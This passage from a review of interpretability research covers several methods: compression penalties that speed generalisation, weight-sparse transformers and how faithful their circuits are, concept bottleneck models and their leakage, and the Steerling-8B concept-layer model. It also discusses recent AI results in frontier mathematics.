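| One attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only one run succeeded |
| One hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's attention weights, per problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's hidden units, per problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

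The best version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organizer reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with it never generalised.

In the versions that compress a whole layer, an organizer with fixed random weights provided most of the saving. Forcing a layer's activity to vary in fewer ways therefore seems to help a great deal, even if the organizer learns nothing about which patterns are regular. For single attention weights, however, the random organizer usually prevented any generalization, so the organizer had to be trained.

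### What twelvefold leaves out

The step count covers only the transformer's training steps. At each step, the computer must also run the organizer, work out how the main network should change to reduce the penalty, and then update the organizer. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation but don't quantify it.

The reported sizes allow a rough estimate of how much computation the organizer adds. The fastest organizer has about 2.4 million weights, compared with about 0.4 million in the transformer, because its input has a place for each of the 9,312 problems. But it processes only 40 attention weights per step, while the transformer processes about 3,000 symbols. The organizer therefore probably adds around a fifth to the computation, which would leave about a tenfold saving.

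The comparison also has a more basic weakness, which is that the two methods weren't tuned equally. The researchers tuned the organizer by trial and error, but for weight decay they chose a strength that made the transformer generalise reliably after about 100,000 steps, without looking for the one that worked fastest. A better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap, and the twelvefold figure also leaves out the tuning runs.

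The fastest version can't be used on language as it stands, because the organizer's input would need a place for every possible text. The versions that compress a whole layer at a time avoid this problem, and the better one still reduced the number of steps by a factor of 7.5. Sheppard and colleagues haven't yet tried either kind on a large model.

### AI at the edge of knowledge

Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to do the most harm at the frontier of knowledge, where data is scarce. They predicted that it would appear as "a clumsiness in grappling with novel material". AI systems have since solved problems at that frontier.

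In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists work on this problem among AI's significant autonomous contributions to mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying the discovery came from "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026)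 reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

The unit distance result is better evidence about what a model can do alone. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But both results count against a strong version of the prediction, that fracture would prevent models trained with gradient descent from contributing much at the frontier.

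Models' success at mathematics doesn't show what their representations look like. A model might succeed because it represents mathematical ideas in a unified way, or because it has a huge collection of disconnected, narrow methods and tries so many approaches that some work, while a proof checker rejects the failures. The second strategy may suit mathematics unusually well because a computer can check each attempt.

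The form of the Riemann proof doesn't settle this either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. A model with well-organised concepts could still produce a very long formal proof, because such proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so the result need not reflect disorder like that in the skull network.

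A weaker version of the prediction could still be true. Models might need less data and computation to make such discoveries if their representations were better organised. To test this, researchers would need to compare how quickly two models learn something new when both do equally well on familiar mathematics but differ in their internal organisation. The division experiment comes closest to this test, but it used a two-layer transformer and arithmetic with only 97 numbers.

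## What does it cost to force a network to be readable?

Penalising irregular activity can make a network more orderly, but it doesn't ensure that a person can understand it. Developers can aim for readability more directly by removing most of the connections between units, which leaves less to follow, or by making the network predict named concepts before it answers. If networks naturally became clearer as they became more capable, these constraints should hurt performance little and might even improve it. Removing connections has so far hurt performance a lot. Predicting named concepts seems to hurt it much less, but partly because information outside those concepts also reaches the answer.

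### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for a model to spread a concept across many units.

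The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every node, meaning a single unit or channel that a layer reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the input. They trained only the switches, to keep errors on the task low with as few nodes switched on as possible.

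In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second unit's signal to the current position.
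3. A positive signal there makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single one more likely.

As a harder test, Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing brackets to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

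They spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

### Smaller circuits, and whether to believe them

At a similar loss on general code, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model. Some of that difference arises simply because a dense model keeps all its weights. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 connections between them no matter how simple the computation is, while a sparse model may have only a handful.

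Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted them in models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a task about question marks, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but only because there were fewer weights everywhere. These circuits made up 15.0% of the network's nodes before the weights were removed, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more afterwards. Sparsity may only help if it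 is imposed while the network is learning. But Zhang's networks kept at least a tenth of their weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest ones, which could also explain the difference.

A small circuit can also misrepresent how the model works. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the circuit that chooses between "he" and "she". Pruning had apparently built the circuit from parts that the model uses for other things.

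In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it on sentences with one man and one woman, where picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also works. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training itself. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which makes the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the full model made the mistake that the circuit predicted.

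### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

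To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. A rule that covered more than half of the text didn't count. The table shows the share of non-zero weights whose rule passed reliably on new text:

| Model | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
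| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The percentages are less meaningful. On a less strict version of the test, using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rate by up to 30 points, though the models' ranking stayed the same.

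The rules can reveal more than a label for a whole unit does. One unit in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not how the weight affects the prediction there.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues measured capability by the loss on general code and readability by the size of the circuits, with smaller circuits being more readable. Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions.

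Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others and has 10,000 non-zero weights, or ten per unit. If the layer grows to 2,000 by 2,000 with the same 10,000 weights, each unit has only five, and those weights can be placed among four million possible connections instead of one million.

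Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run, because the chips used for neural networks are designed to multiply whole blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also couldn't scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

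Even with size and sparsity fixed, training on more text improved a network's predictions but generally made its circuits larger and so harder to read. How networks rank on readability also depends on what "readable" means. Allowing more non-zero weights made circuits larger, but generally made it easier to replace each node's activity with a simple on-or-off value.

A developer might not need to run the sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned translations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

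Other kinds of sparsity appear to reduce performance much less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a language model that was trained further so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's.

### Concepts before the answer

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only that list to give its answer. To identify a bird, it might predict wing colour and bill shape, then choose the species from those. The last step is often a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name and the standard design in 2020.

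Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared six recent versions with an ordinary image network. Three pass on a plain yes or no for each concept, and three pass on graded scores or vectors. The table gives the range of accuracy in each group:

| Pictures | Ordinary network | Graded concepts | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
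| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

For birds, the bottleneck barely lowers accuracy. But on PartImageNet, the yes-or-no models fail even though they get 98% of the concepts right. The data set has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many animals share parts such as a head, a body, feet and a tail. Even a classifier given the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy.

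### What the names leave out

The graded models on PartImageNet reach 71–75% accuracy with the same 40 concepts. If the concepts themselves support only about 12%, most of that accuracy must come from other information in the scores, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell cars from buses, and its only concept is "has wheels". A correct yes-or-no answer can't distinguish them, because both have wheels. But if the model scores cars 0.91 and buses 0.97, its last step can use that difference to separate them perfectly. A person reading the scores learns only that both vehicles have wheels.

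*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a measure of this. In the version that Alshami and colleagues use, the leakage of concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_i;y)-I(c_i^{*};y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's score, $c_i^{*}$ is the true value and $y$ is the correct answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With equal numbers of cars and buses, $H(y)$ is one bit. Knowing the score removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing the true value removes none, so the leakage is 1.

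Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the yes-or-no models and more in the graded ones. The measure tests one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. Accuracy may not reveal leakage at all. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares pairs of models that perform about equally well but leak by different amounts.

A blunter test is to retrain a model after giving each picture another picture's concept labels. The labels then contain no information about the picture or the answer, so a model that still answers well must be using information other than the labeled concepts, which is called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this test and reports strong leakage in LF-CBM, an existing design that uses graded scores.

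Preventing leakage means that the list of concepts limits performance. *Chat-CBM* (2025) has a language model answer from the concepts as words instead of numerical scores. This removes the extra information that scores can carry, but leaves the model with less information when the list is incomplete.

Named concepts didn't make these models good at new combinations of attributes either. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance. They had probably learned which attributes occur together in each species, so they could recognise the species and report its usual bill without checking the bill in the picture.

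### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck should also let a person fix a mistake, so that if a model wrongly reports a red wing, the person can change that entry and the answer updates. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by raising the scores of concepts that the labels listed as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits corrected 41% of the wrong answers and changed fewer than 3% of the right ones. A control that broke the match between names and scores lowered accuracy slightly, to 81.08%, so the names mattered. This is a favourable case, though, because the edits came from existing labels and not from a person who has to find the mistake.

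Correcting a model's concepts can also make it less accurate. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which uses artificial pictures of robots, supplying the true values of automatically generated concepts lowered accuracy. Supplying the model's own predictions lowered it by a similar amount, so the drop can't have come from the new values being true. In one of the designs, an edit replaces the exact score with a standard high or low one. If the last step had been relying on information hidden in the exact score, the edit would have removed it. Such leakage would undermine the ability to correct concepts, which is what makes a bottleneck useful.

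### A bottleneck in a language model

No list of concepts covers everything that people write about, so a strict bottleneck would severely limit a language model. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has about 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones that it learns by itself, and a remainder for whatever neither captures. Just before the output layer, the model adds the three together:

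$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \bar h\cdot W_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $\hat k$ is the sum of the active named concepts' vectors, $\hat u$ is the corresponding sum for unnamed concepts, $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, and $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for word $y$. Each word's score therefore splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the named concepts that contributed most to part of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

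In this respect it is stricter than adding concept prediction to the training loss, because the contributions describe the sum that the model computes. But that sum may still be hard to read. Concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer comes from named ones. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder in smaller models. Every prediction then went through a concept, but the models lost so much capability that Guide Labs kept the remainder.

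With the remainder in place, the reported drop in performance is modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and describes the layer's effect as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale, but the offset refers to the slopes of fitted curves, not to the loss itself. The largest of these smaller models used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computation, and there was no 8-billion-weight version without the concept layer for comparison.

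These experiments also give some support to the idea that interpretability and capability can improve together when training rewards both. As the smaller models received more computation, they predicted text better and improved on all four interpretability measures used by Guide Labs, their developer. Training directly encourages three of the four. The fourth is whether a concept's vector favours words related to the concept's name, which a language model rated from 1 to 5, giving Steerling-8B an average of 3.77.

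Editing a concept can have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept related to publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely because their vectors pointed away from the concept. Its final method lowers only the scores of words that the concept favours.

### Sparse, named and object-level

The constraints in these experiments produce three kinds of structure. Sparse structure limits how many parts interact, named structure ties a part to a familiar word, and object-level structure keeps one object's properties separate from another's. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit is sparse, but they had to work out what its units stood for. Steerling-8B has thousands of named concepts but computes them with an ordinary dense transformer. Slots separate objects without naming their properties.

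A bottleneck with perfect concepts can still fail to record which colour belongs to which shape. A yes-or-no list of colours and shapes is the same for a picture of a red square and a blue circle as for one of a blue square and a red circle. This is known as the binding problem. With graded scores, the model could encode the difference by giving red a score of 0.9 when the square is red and 0.8 when the circle is. Its answers would be correct, but a person reading the concepts would see the same four names for both pictures.
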